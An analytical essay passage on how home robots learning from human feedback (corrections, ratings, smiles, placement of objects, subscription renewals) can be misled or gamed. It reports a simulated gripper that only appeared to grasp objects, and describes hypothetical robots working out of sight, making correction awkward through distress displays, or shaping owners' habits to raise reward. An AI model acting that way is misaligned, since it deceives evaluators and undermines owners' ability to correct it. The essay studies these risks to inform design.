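The timing of a correction also carries information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm moving objects. They trained one model on how people corrected the arm, assuming the new motion was better than the one it replaced. They trained another on when people stepped in, assuming the arm's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then.

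The first model was especially good at inferring where the person wanted the object. The second was better at forecasting how soon someone would intervene, with an average error of just under a second in preliminary runs. Both worked about as well for people who were not in the training data. The researchers used recordings, so they could not show that a robot using the models would need fewer corrections. A forecast could help a robot fix a mistake before its owner has to intervene, but it could also help a robot rewarded for avoiding corrections to finish before its owner can intervene.

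*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives people a narrower role. Their corrections determine when the robot should adjust its movements and which combinations of joints it may use, but the robot learns what adjustment to make from success at the task. A detector trained on the moments just before corrections activated in all ten runs without a person, while one trained on moments when a person was already correcting the robot activated in none. Since the reward comes from the task, pleasing the person who corrects the robot would not increase its reward. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) considers changes to a robot's surroundings as another form of correction.

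*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the absence of a correction can be treated as approval. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without corrections, the arm would have failed a quarter of its attempts for half the participants and three-quarters for the rest.

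| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts heading for failure that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Attempts heading for success that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

By these rates, people stayed silent after about 21 of the poor robot's 64 attempts, and about five of those, or a quarter, were failures. For the good robot, the share was about 1%. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, and advise trusting silence less when a robot is highly competent. But their percentages don't match the rates in the table. If the table is right, silence is weaker evidence of success when the robot is unreliable, and families are likely to get unreliable robots first.

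### The case for several signals and for asking

A robot that uses several signals doesn't have to rely on any one of them. In the earlier model of engagement as a proxy, half of any apparent gain is real when the value and the error in a signal vary equally and independently. Averaging k such signals, whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, raises the real share to

1 / (1 + (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

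Four signals bring it to 80% if their errors are unrelated, but only to about 62% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Smiles, warm tones and thumbs-ups may all increase because the robot is charming, so together they add less than they seem to. A towel that the owner has to refold is more independent evidence.

This calculation assumes that the errors stay the same while the robot learns. If the reward is a sum of signals, the robot can raise it through whichever signal is easiest to influence, and each new signal may be easier to influence than the existing ones. A designer could instead use the lowest signal as the reward, so that charming the user would not raise it while the towels were still crooked. But one faulty sensor could then keep the reward low even when the robot had done good work.

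Combining signals also has technical drawbacks. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), existing methods needed either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning. The argument about incentives applies most directly to reinforcement learning.

A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty has another advantage, because it can tell when a question is worthwhile. Suppose it estimates a probability p, at least one half, that the towels go in the bathroom. Putting them in the right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0, and interrupting the owner costs c. Acting on its best guess earns p on average, and asking earns 1 − c. It should therefore ask when

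c < 1 − p.

At p = 0.6, a question is worth asking if the burden of the interruption is no more than 0.4. At p = 0.95, the limit is 0.05, so the robot asks less often as it learns.

In the formal problem that Bajcsy and colleagues set out, the weights θ are hidden, and a robot following the ideal policy would sometimes act to learn more about them. But computing that policy takes too long for a moving arm. The version they built assumes that θ will be known at the next moment, so the robot never acts to gather information.

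This shortcut removes some risks as well. The full reward at each moment is

θ · φ − λ‖u‖²,

where φ is the feature scores at that moment, u is the force the owner applies and λ sets the penalty for making her work. A robot that planned for her reactions could reduce the penalty by carrying the mug well, or by carrying it where she can't reach. The working version plans as if nobody will touch it, so it can't plan to avoid her. Its model also holds θ fixed during a task, which means that no plan could seem profitable because it changed what she wants. A robot that could plan around its owner's responses would be better at asking useful questions, but it would also be better at avoiding her corrections.

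### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

People also rate the same action differently depending on what they have seen before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (50).

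The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two rounds, it either crossed the green squares ("bad"), took a safe but roundabout route ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers compared ratings of the dog's first step in that round.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step in the third |
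|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely, and the average after bad behaviour was only modestly above zero, but the difference between the bad group and each of the others was statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings are close to what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

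A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much more total reward the learner can expect from taking it in a given situation than from behaving as usual. The advantage of a good action shrinks toward zero as the action becomes routine, which could explain why trainers give less feedback over time, though they may also just get tired. The COACH algorithm treats trainers' ratings as advantages, and it learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

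Many other methods assume that a rating depends only on the action. Tests with simulated trainers can miss where this assumption fails, because a trainer that follows a fixed rule doesn't change its standards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the experiments on one such method, policy shaping, used a simulated trainer instead of people.

A robot that simply adds up its ratings might gain by getting worse and then recovering. Suppose its owner gives g points of praise for each unit of improvement and takes away l points for each unit of decline. A slump of size D followed by a full recovery earns

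(g − l) × D.

If a user responds as strongly to the robot's lapses as to its progress, the robot gains nothing by slipping and then recovering. But if she praises progress warmly and overlooks small lapses, it gains from every such cycle. The dog experiment didn't test this, but MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which treating human feedback as an ordinary reward produced "positive reward cycles", where a learner repeats the same loop of actions to collect praise.

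The 2025 correction experiment suggests a limit to such tactics. The paper advises designers to consider having a robot occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes so that people make fewer unnecessary corrections. In the experiment, however, people corrected about 67% of the poor robot's attempts and 32% of the good one's. A robot rewarded for avoiding corrections would therefore lose reward by becoming generally incompetent, and could gain only from mistakes too small for anyone to bother correcting.

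### Getting more feedback from a trainer

A learner can also affect how much feedback people give. In 2013, Guangliang Li and colleagues studied this with TAMER, a method in which an agent learns to predict its trainer's ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Some trainers saw a display of the agent's performance and others a display of its uncertainty. Both displays led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display led to a better-performing agent. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes related work in which the agent showed people how it compared with agents that others had trained.

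The researchers designed these displays to help the agent learn, and the displays showed accurate information. But if a home robot controlled its own displays and its reward counted replies as engagement, it could raise that reward by asking where the towels go long after it had learned the answer. The 2013 result is a reason to be careful with the argument about asking, because displaying uncertainty brought in more feedback without making the agent better at its task.

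*Facial Feedback* investigates whether an agent can use its trainer's facial expressions as a reward. This would spare people from pressing buttons, but expressions they don't intend as feedback may not reflect how well the agent is doing. Someone may frown at a phone call or smile at a robot that has just fallen over.

People may also change their expressions once they know the robot is learning from them. Del Duchetto and colleagues recorded museum visitors who knew the robot was filming, but nobody told them that the researchers would measure engagement, so they had no reason to exaggerate it. An owner who knows the robot learns from smiles could smile on purpose when it does well, much as music listeners press "like" more often when they believe it matters. That would give her more control over what the robot learns, as long as it can't get the same smile in an easier way.

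### Learning to look successful

People giving a robot feedback can judge only what they see. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was being trained to grasp an object, using human judgements of short video clips. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

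Evaluators approved clips that looked like a grasp, so training reinforced whatever produced those clips. The robot didn't need a model of the evaluators or a plan to deceive them. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained likewise got good ratings for failures its users couldn't see.

A laundry-folding robot could learn to put the neat side of a towel on top. Richer feedback helps here if it comes from a different view of the towels, such as the owner unfolding one to check it. Adding a smile and a spoken comment to her rating would help little, because all three would depend on the same glance at the pile.

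### Three ways to reduce corrections

Suppose a robot's weekly score is the number of times its owner smiles at it minus the number of times she corrects it. The number of corrections is a product of three things:

corrections = mistakes × share she sees × share of those she corrects

The robot can reduce any of the three. It can do better work, work out of sight, or make correction awkward, for instance by drooping and apologizing at length whenever the owner touches its arm. Franklin and Ashton cite research by Briggs and Scheutz on how robots' displays of protest and distress affect people, and in Horstmann's experiment a robot's pleading made people hesitate to switch it off. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner also smiles to reassure the robot when it droops.

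| What the robot does | Mistakes | Share she sees | Share of those she corrects | Corrections | Smiles | Score | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 10 | 80% | 75% | 6 | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Does better work | 5 | 80% | 75% | 3 | 22 | 19 | 2 |
| Works out of sight | 10 | 40% | 75% | 3 | 18 | 15 | 7 |
| Makes correction awkward | 10 | 80% | 37.5% | 3 | 24 | 21 | 7 |

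All three changes halve the number of corrections, and the robot that makes correction awkward gets the highest score. Adding smiles to the reward made the problem worse, because the three would have tied without them.

The most useful extra signal is the number of mistakes an inspection finds in the finished chores. That number falls from four to two if the robot does better work and rises to seven in the other two cases. A record of whether the owner was in the room then distinguishes those two cases, because she sees fewer mistakes only if the robot works out of sight. A person or a camera that the robot can't obstruct should do the inspection, or the robot may learn to block the view, as the simulated gripper did.

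Neither signal shows why something changed. An owner may prefer her robot to work while she is out, which also lowers the share of mistakes she sees. She may correct fewer of them because she is tired, or because she has lowered her standards, as people seemed to do with the poor robot in the 2025 experiment. The seven mistakes left would still show that the work hadn't improved.

Inspection works much less well for companion robots than for robots that do chores. Someone can see a crooked towel after the robot has finished, but bad advice or needless flattery leaves nothing visible to inspect. Even with a transcript, someone has to judge what the robot said, and if that person is the owner, her judgement may depend on how the robot has been treating her.

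## How rearranging a home and its routines can change what people want

A robot that empties the dishwasher also decides which mug stands at the front of the cupboard. People tend to take what is nearest, so the robot may mistake a result of its own tidying for its owner's taste. This can happen even though she usually isn't thinking about the robot when she takes a mug, which makes her choice seem a better sign of what she likes than a smile or a rating.

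A placement effect is a change in how often people choose something, caused only by where it is placed. Recommenders produce placement effects because users see the top of a feed first, but a recommender can rearrange only a screen. A robot with arms can move food, tools and furniture, and one that cooks or cleans also affects when people eat and which rooms they use. These arrangements keep influencing people when the robot is idle.

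### Layouts that make people easier to predict

Roboticists already use layout to influence people, openly and to improve cooperation. In *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Tung and Roncone (2024) describe an algorithm they developed with two colleagues that arranges a shared workspace so that a robot can tell early what a person is reaching for.

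Suppose two mugs stand 60 cm from a woman's hand and 10 cm from each other, and her hand has moved 20 cm straight toward the left one. For each mug, the algorithm compares her route with the most direct one. If the cost of a route is its length in centimetres, this gives

detour = distance travelled + distance remaining − direct distance,

and the probability that she wants a mug is proportional to e^(−detour). The detour is zero for the left mug and only 0.4 cm for the right one, so the algorithm gives the left mug a probability of about 60%. If the mugs stood 60 cm apart, going on to the right one would mean a detour of 13 cm, and the algorithm would be almost certain that she wanted the left.

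A layout scores well if the person's true goal is much more probable than any other goal at every stage of the task, and it loses points for wrong guesses. The algorithm searches for good layouts by moving objects and adding virtual barriers. In the tabletop experiment, people saw these barriers through an augmented-reality headset and had to reach around them.

Twenty people first tried such layouts online in the cooking game Overcooked, fetching ingredients and delivering soups with no robot involved. Software predicted the player's next destination at least as accurately in the layout optimized for predictability as in any of the three other layouts, except about 30% of the way along a route, where it did worse.

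In the second experiment, twelve people took turns with a robot arm to put cubes in order. The person reached first, and the robot guessed which cube they wanted so that it could take a different one. With both rearranged cubes and virtual barriers, its guesses during the first half of a reach were significantly more accurate than with cubes sorted by colour and shape. The prediction model reached about 90% accuracy with half the training data. The variance of people's hand positions fell by 61%, compared with 45% for barriers alone and 17% for moving the cubes alone. The method would therefore help much less if the robot had no headset in which to show people the barriers.

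The participants could still pick any cube the task allowed. The algorithm's score treats every goal alike, so it gains nothing by making one cube more popular. A learner rewarded only for guessing correctly could benefit from doing so. If an owner uses each of two mugs half the time, a robot that guesses before she moves will be right half the time. If it puts one mug in front and she takes that one on 70% of mornings, it can guess that mug every day and be right 70% of the time without having learned anything about her. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender likewise gained by making people predictable.

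### Rooms arranged for residents and robots

A wheeled robot may be too wide to pass between a bed and a wall, however well it plans its route. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Rearrange Indoor Scenes for Human-Robot Co-Activity*, approached this problem by moving the furniture. Their software looks for the layout that minimizes

(disruption to furniture that belongs together) + β × (a penalty for poor robot access),

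where β sets how much the robot's needs count. To decide what belongs together, it combines how often and how closely pieces of furniture appear together in a dataset of rooms with a database of associations between words. It therefore keeps a nightstand by the bed but doesn't tie a desk chair to the bed just because the two happen to be close.

In 154 test rooms, the new layouts gave the robot an average of 14% more accessible space and 30% more objects to interact with. Eleven people then rated the original and rearranged versions of seven rooms from 1 to 5 for how natural they looked and how well they would suit daily activities. Five of the rearranged rooms tended to score slightly lower than the originals, but the differences were not statistically significant. The other two scored much lower. In one, the bed faced an odd way, and in the other, a desk blocked a chair.

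Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the rooms remained acceptable, but the evidence for this is weak. With 11 ratings of each version, the smallest drop the test could reliably detect was about 1.2 standard deviations (√(16/11), from the sample-size formula), and residents might well notice a smaller one. The published statistics for the two bad rooms also contain an error, since a t value of 1.0 with ten degrees of freedom corresponds to a p of about 0.34, not the reported 0.003 or less. Still, the visible faults in those rooms make the low ratings believable. The raters were judging pictures of strangers' rooms, not rooms they had to live in.

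The first term in the formula represents the residents. Without it, a robot would be rewarded only for finishing chores, and it could gain by pushing furniture against the walls until somebody objected. If it moved an armchair a few centimetres each time it cleaned, the residents might not think any single move was worth objecting to.

Residents can also rearrange the home themselves. An owner who picks up cables and lifts chairs so that her robot vacuum can get through is adapting the room to the machine, even if the vacuum learns nothing from her. If she still kept the floors bare after giving up the vacuum, that would suggest she had come to prefer them that way and wasn't just putting up with them.

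A layout that suits one robot may not suit another. Wang's team optimized the same living areas for a small robot and a large one, and found that the benefits carried over only partly from one robot to the other. A family that has arranged its home around one model would therefore have some reason to buy that model again, whatever they thought of it.

### How much placement changes choice

The best evidence on placement comes from food. In *Altering the availability or proximity of food, alcohol, and tobacco products*, Hollands, Carter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 randomized trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Eighteen of the trials tested proximity, most by changing how far a snack or drink was from the participants. Across 12 of these, with 1,098 people in total, participants ate 0.60 standard deviations less of a food when it was farther away.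 That is about 38 fewer kilocalories from a typical 200-kilocalorie snack.

Hollands and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as low. Most of the 24 trials took place in laboratories, the reviewers had concerns about bias in 20 of them, and the effect was larger in studies at high risk of bias. It was also larger when only one food was on offer, which suggests that distance partly discourages people from eating at all. Only one trial, with 41 people, measured how distance affected which food people selected, which is closer to choosing a mug. It found a reduction of 0.65 standard deviations, and the reviewers consider that evidence very uncertain.

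Placement is one kind of nudge, a change to how options are presented that leaves all of them available. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data to correct for journals' tendency to publish successes, and the average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category closest to placement, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also found an average near zero.

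A standard conversion turns these figures into choices between two mugs. For an owner who would otherwise use each mug half the time, an effect of size d gives the front mug a share of

1 / (1 + e^(−πd/√3)).

The table's estimate for nudges that make an option more accessible comes from *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* and is based on only seven observations.

| Estimate | Effect size (d) | Share of mornings with the front mug |
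|---|---|---|
| Eating less of a food placed farther away | 0.60 | 75% |
| Accessibility nudges | 0.43 | 69% |
| Structure nudges, before correction | 0.58 | 74% |
| Structure nudges, corrected | 0.12 | 55% |
| Structure nudges, corrected, most precise results only | 0.23 | 60% |

The conversion is rough, especially for the first row, where the outcome is how much people eat rather than which of two things they choose. But it suggests that the 70% in the mug example is plausible for a strong placement effect and too high for an average one.

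An average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post, points out that effects still vary widely between nudges after either correction, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in the other. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the models imply average effects of 0.26 and 0.44, respectively. The post treats this as support for nudging, but most of the 0.44 follows from the variation alone. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an average of 0.40.

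The variation matters more for an adaptive robot than for a government choosing one nudge for everybody, because the robot can try several arrangements and keep whichever works. Suppose the effects of different kitchen arrangements average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of ten would then have an expected effect of about 0.46, enough for the person to choose the front mug almost exactly 70% of the time. The robot would need enough mornings to identify the best arrangement, and arrangements within one kitchen may vary less than nudges in published studies do. Still, the corrected averages are much less reassuring when a robot can keep the arrangements that work best.

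### Two mugs and a swap

Suppose an owner has a blue mug and a red mug and doesn't care which she uses. Putting a mug in front raises her chance of using it each morning from 50% to 70%. The robot happens to put the blue mug in front, observes that she uses it on 70% of mornings, concludes that she prefers it and keeps it there. If the robot had started with the red mug in front, it would have concluded that she prefers red.

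So far, the robot has misread its owner without changing what she wants. It gains nothing from the mistake, because she would take the front mug just as often if that mug were red. The mistake doesn't harm her either, unless she has a mild preference. Suppose she would choose red 60% of the time if neither mug were in front. Putting the blue mug in front raises its share from 40% to 60%, so the robot wrongly concludes that she prefers blue. This can happen whenever her preference is weaker than the placement effect.

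Let t be her taste for the blue mug, measured as a share of mornings, and f the effect of the front position. The share of mornings on which she uses the blue mug is then:

blue in front: P₁ = 0.5 + t + f

red in front: P₂ = 0.5 + t − f

If the blue mug always stays in front, the robot has one equation and two unknowns, however many mornings it observes. Swapping the mugs supplies the second equation, and then

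t = (P₁ + P₂ − 1) / 2 and f = (P₁ − P₂) / 2.

| Owner | Uses blue when it is in front | Uses blue when red is in front | Taste for blue (t) | Effect of the front position (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 70% | 30% | 0 | 20 points |
| Prefers blue and ignores position | 70% | 70% | 20 points | 0 |
| Used to be indifferent, now has a habit of using blue | 85% | 45% | 15 points | 20 points |
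| Has a habit of reaching for the front | 85% | 15% | 0 | 35 points |

The first two owners look identical before the swap. About 25 mornings with each arrangement are enough to tell them apart, according to the sample-size formula. The test is also little trouble, since moving a mug takes seconds and an owner who doesn't like the change can reach past it.

The third owner's taste has shifted. After months with the blue mug in front, she looks for it wherever it stands. The fourth owner has formed a habit of reaching for that spot on the shelf, and she would use any mug that stood there. Without swapping the mugs' positions, the robot would see both owners use the blue mug 85% of the time and could not tell which habit had formed.

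A single swap test doesn't show where a taste came from, because an owner who has always liked blue by 15 points would produce the same numbers as the third owner. To detect a shift, the robot needs an early test and a later one. Each test takes about 70 mornings per arrangement, so the two take roughly 280 mornings, and the long first test would itself delay the habit. The swap also doesn't distinguish a habit from a liking. If the owner returns to using both mugs equally after some weeks with red in front, the habit was shallow. Asking her which mug she would miss might answer this sooner.

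Once habits can form, the robot gains an incentive to create them. Suppose it earns a point each time its owner uses the mug it has put in front. If it alternates the mugs every morning, it earns 0.7 points a day on average, indefinitely. If it always puts the blue mug in front, it earns 0.7 at first and 0.85 once she has the habit of using that mug. Unlike the cooking robot, it gives up no points at the start, so it could create the habit without planning ahead, by repeating what had worked.

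The 15 points are invented. There is also less evidence that repeated choices change people's tastes than that placement changes their choices. Most of the food trials took place in laboratories, so they can't show whether tastes change at home, and Hollands's team call for studies in real settings over sustained periods. Similarly, Tung and Roncone don't know whether people would keep reaching in the predictable way once the virtual barriers were gone. Franklin and colleagues think people often come to like what they do, which suggests that rearranging a cupboard would change tastes somewhat, but how much is unknown.

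Statistical corrections can't replace the swap. Huang and colleagues would borrow one from recommenders that gives extra weight to options the robot rarely offered, but if the red mug has never been in front, there are no such mornings to weight. Another approach is to infer a person's biases along with her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this in a simple simulated world. A robot's model could include a tendency to take whatever is nearest, which would at least put the right explanation among the candidates. But a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences, as the paper notes, and if the blue mug is always in front, even a thousand mornings would fit a preference for blue and a habit of taking the nearest mug equally well.

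### Reading a room that the robot arranged

A robot can also learn from a home without watching anybody. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. A robot sent across the room should therefore avoid the vase too, even if nobody has mentioned it.

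Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room as the robot finds it:

p(room | preferences) = sum over possible histories of p(history | preferences)

It then favours the preferences that make the state of the room most probable. In small simulated worlds, a robot using this method walked around the vase and, after finding two apples in a basket, harvested more without being told to. But it broke a vase that stood far from any route the resident would have taken, because it could not infer her wishes from finding that vase intact.

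*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet with no footprints, from which a robot can infer that people avoid stepping on it. But the carpet would be just as clean if the robot had left a laundry basket in the way for a month. The inference would then fail because the robot, rather than the people, had shaped the room.

The mugs show how quickly the error can grow. Suppose an owner who prefers the blue mug would leave it in front on 90% of days, an indifferent owner would do so on 50%, and a new robot considers the two kinds of owner equally likely. If the robot finds that its owner has left the blue mug in front, it should raise its probability that she prefers blue from 50% to 64%, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5). If the robot put the mug there itself, the mug's position is no evidence of her preference. But if the robot ignores its own role and counts every morning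 as a new observation, after five mornings it will be 95% sure that she prefers blue.

In one simulation by Shah and colleagues, a toy train ran around a track by itself. The algorithm knew how the train moved, so it didn't conclude that the resident cared where the train was. Similarly, a home robot could avoid mistaking the results of its own tidying for the resident's preferences if it kept a record of what it had moved. However, the researchers gave their algorithm complete knowledge of how each simulated world worked, and they list learning this in a real environment as an unsolved problem.

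Even with such a record, a robot would have to interpret what it means when its owner leaves things where the robot put them. In the simulations, the longer the algorithm assumed the resident had lived with an intact vase, the more confident it was that she wanted it intact. That inference is reasonable because she could have knocked the vase over any day. If a robot reasons the same way about a cupboard it arranged, it will treat six months without a complaint as strong approval, even though the owner may never have thought about the cupboard.

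A robot can learn the most about its owner's wishes from a room on its first day, before it has moved anything, unless another robot has worked there before. A replacement without its predecessor's records will find a home that the earlier robot has arranged for years, and it may mistake that arrangement for what the owner wants.

### Dinner at seven

A robot that cooks also influences when the household eats. Suppose a family would like to eat at seven on half of evenings and at eight on the rest. The robot serves dinner at seven, the family eats at seven on 95% of evenings, and the robot infers that they prefer seven.

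Serving dinner at a fixed time is more like removing an option than moving it farther away, because there is no hot dinner at eight unless somebody asks for it, while the mug behind the front one is still within reach. In three small trials that Hollands's team combined, offering fewer options of a particular kind of food reduced how much of it people selected by 1.13 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.65 for distance, though both figures are very imprecise.

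Swapping the times would show the robot that the family eats when the food is ready. It would reveal little about when they would like to eat, because few people would let a hot meal sit for an hour to eat at the time they prefer. The robot would learn more by preparing the ingredients and starting to cook only when somebody asks. It would still learn slowly, since a family has one dinner a day. To detect a 20-percentage-point change in a habit, such as how often everyone eats together, it would need about 100 evenings on each schedule. That would take more than six months, during which a new school term or a new job could also change the habit.

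People also fit other commitments around a routine. Once dinner is reliably over by half past seven, a daughter may join a choir that meets at eight. If the robot then offers to serve at eight, the family will sincerely refuse. The robot's schedule has helped create a reason to eat early, though nobody's taste in mealtimes has changed. Franklin and colleagues tie preferences to circumstances, so by their account this still counts as a change in what the family wants. The change would also survive a swap test, because the choir will still meet at eight.

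Portions can create a similar loop. Replication Index describes a cafeteria experiment by Diliberti and colleagues in which customers ate more on days when the staff served larger portions. The way the researchers measured the effect exaggerated the published figure of 3.08 standard deviations, but the effect on calories in the whole meal was still about 0.80. A robot that treats an empty plate as a sign that someone wanted more could increase the portion, see another empty plate and increase it again.

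The robot's own position can also mislead it. Amazon's Astro kept returning to the same one or two rooms partly because its presence in those rooms led people to use it there.

### Changes that people can see and undo

Placement is a milder influence than most of what people fear from recommenders. An owner can see both mugs and swap them in a second, which immediately ends the direct effect of the front position, though any habit or taste it has created lasts longer. Raters in the furniture study quickly spotted the misplaced bed and the blocked chair, so a robot would have trouble disguising a large change to a room.

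However, noticing an arrangement doesn't necessarily weaken its effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that nudges influence people whether or not somebody discloses them. Their effect does depend on whether a person already wanted the option. An owner who dislikes the blue mug will therefore probably reach past it, wherever the robot puts it. But people often want things that conflict. Someone who is trying to lose weight may also want the biscuits, and a robot that keeps them at the front of the cupboard would favour the second wish over the first.

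Some changes are also harder to notice than a swapped mug. If the robot does the shopping, its owner may not realize that it has stopped buying something and, as with a feed, she doesn't see the alternatives. Other changes are harder to undo. Putting an armchair back takes a minute, but a family can't recover what the robot has thrown away, and a daughter who has joined a choir won't leave it just because dinner could now be later.

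How easily an owner can undo a change also depends on her physical abilities. The food trials found larger effects at greater distances, and somebody who can't reach the back of a shelf may have to use whichever mug is at the front. If she also needs the robot to move things for her, she can undo its changes only by asking it to.

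## Who chooses the robot's reward and what the maker earns from

An owner who can't manage without her robot is unlikely to give it up, which may benefit the company that made it. The company's engineers choose the robot's reward, and its managers decide which software version to ship. Both decisions probably depend in part on what the company charges for, so robot makers may or may not have the same reason to pursue engagement as companies that run recommenders.

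### Paying for attention and paying for chores

A company that sells ads in a feed earns more the longer people look at the feed, because it can show them more ads. Engagement is a flawed proxy for what users want, but it closely tracks the company's revenue.

Someone who buys a robot for housework pays to have chores done, and the maker gains nothing if folding the towels takes all afternoon. Slow work also makes the product worse. For example, 1X's home humanoid, NEO, runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so an hour spent on one pile of laundry leaves less time for the dishes.

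The numbers companies advertise reflect this difference. Figure reported how often its robots finished a whole chore, and the published fleet systems also used task success as their reward. By contrast, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that the makers of many AI-companion apps advertise session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms. An advertised number may not be the training reward, but it suggests what the company wants customers or investors to value.

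### What NEO's customers pay and what they can refuse

1X sells NEO for $20,000 with early delivery, or offers it by subscription for $499 a month with later delivery, according to the company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Market Business News found both prices still on the order page in autumn 2026. Buyers also get a three-year warranty and premium support, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Subscribers never own the robot and pay until they return it, as TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* explains. Merritt reports a minimum subscription of six months.

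These terms could still change. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the company can revise the price until it accepts an order, and it specifies any minimum subscription period in each customer's invitation. Customers see the full terms of sale only when they buy.

Owners have a fair amount of control over 1X's remote experts, who can't connect until the owner allows it. Lights on the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected, and 1X promises to blur people in the expert's view. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can stop a scheduled task at any time.

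Owners can also refuse to let 1X train on data from their homes. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X promises not to sell this data or use it to profile owners. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO works without data sharing, although it sometimes sends sensor readings to 1X's servers to complete a chore. The servers are not supposed to keep these readings.

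1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which customers accept when they pre-order, covers matters such as contact details, payments and website visits, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or the training of its models. The promises about home data appear in the FAQ but not in the policy, and the terms of sale may or may not make them binding.

Opting out protects an owner's data but does less to protect her from what the company learns in other homes. If 1X began to reward long conversations, an update trained on data from those homes could make her robot more talkative even if she had shared no data. Opting out late also has limits. The lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that a company can rarely remove all trace of someone's data from a trained model.

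### What a renewal rewards

A subscription gives the maker a financial interest in what happens after delivery. If a fraction c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber pays for 1/c months, so the expected income from one robot is

$499 / c.

If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the maker collects an average of $9,980 from each subscriber. At 2.5% the average is $19,960, about the same as an outright sale, and at 2% it is $24,950. The calculation ignores the minimum period and the cost of taking robots back, but it shows how much a maker can gain from a small fall in cancellations.

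The obvious way to reduce cancellations is to make the robot better at chores. If a subscriber keeps paying because the laundry gets done, that is good evidence that the robot is useful to her, and much better evidence than the time she spends looking at it. The subscription costs almost $6,000 a year, which also gives her a strong reason to ask whether the robot is worth the money.

But renewal depends on how well she could manage without the robot as well as on how well it works. Let W be the value to her of a month with the robot, before paying for it, and A the value of a month without it. She renews when

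W − A > 499.

The maker can widen this gap by raising W or lowering A. In the table's invented values, her life without the robot was worth $250 a month before it arrived.

| | Month with the robot (W) | Month without it (A) | Gap | Does she renew? | Her position after paying, compared with before the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $700 | $250 | $450 | No | $49 worse |
| The robot gets better at chores | $800 | $250 | $550 | Yes | $51 better |
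| She loses the ability to manage alone | $700 | $150 | $550 | Yes | $49 worse |

In the last two rows, the company records the same renewal and the same $499. The owner in the last row is right to renew, because cancelling would now leave her with only $150. In the cooking example, dependence raised the robot's reward because the owner's ratings rose. Here dependence raises it even though she values the robot no more than she did at first, so a reward based on renewals can favour dependence where a reward based on satisfaction would not.

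How far a chore robot could lower A is uncertain. People rarely forget simple chores such as folding towels. Cooking skills are easier to lose, but 1X has blocked NEO from cooking at first. The robot is more likely to lower A through the information it holds. Jang and colleagues say that NEO's memory will let it keep grocery lists, remind owners of birthdays and track their progress in language lessons. An owner who returned the robot might have to rebuild these records, even if she had lost no skills. Many software subscriptions keep customers in the same way, without needing a learning algorithm to discover the tactic.

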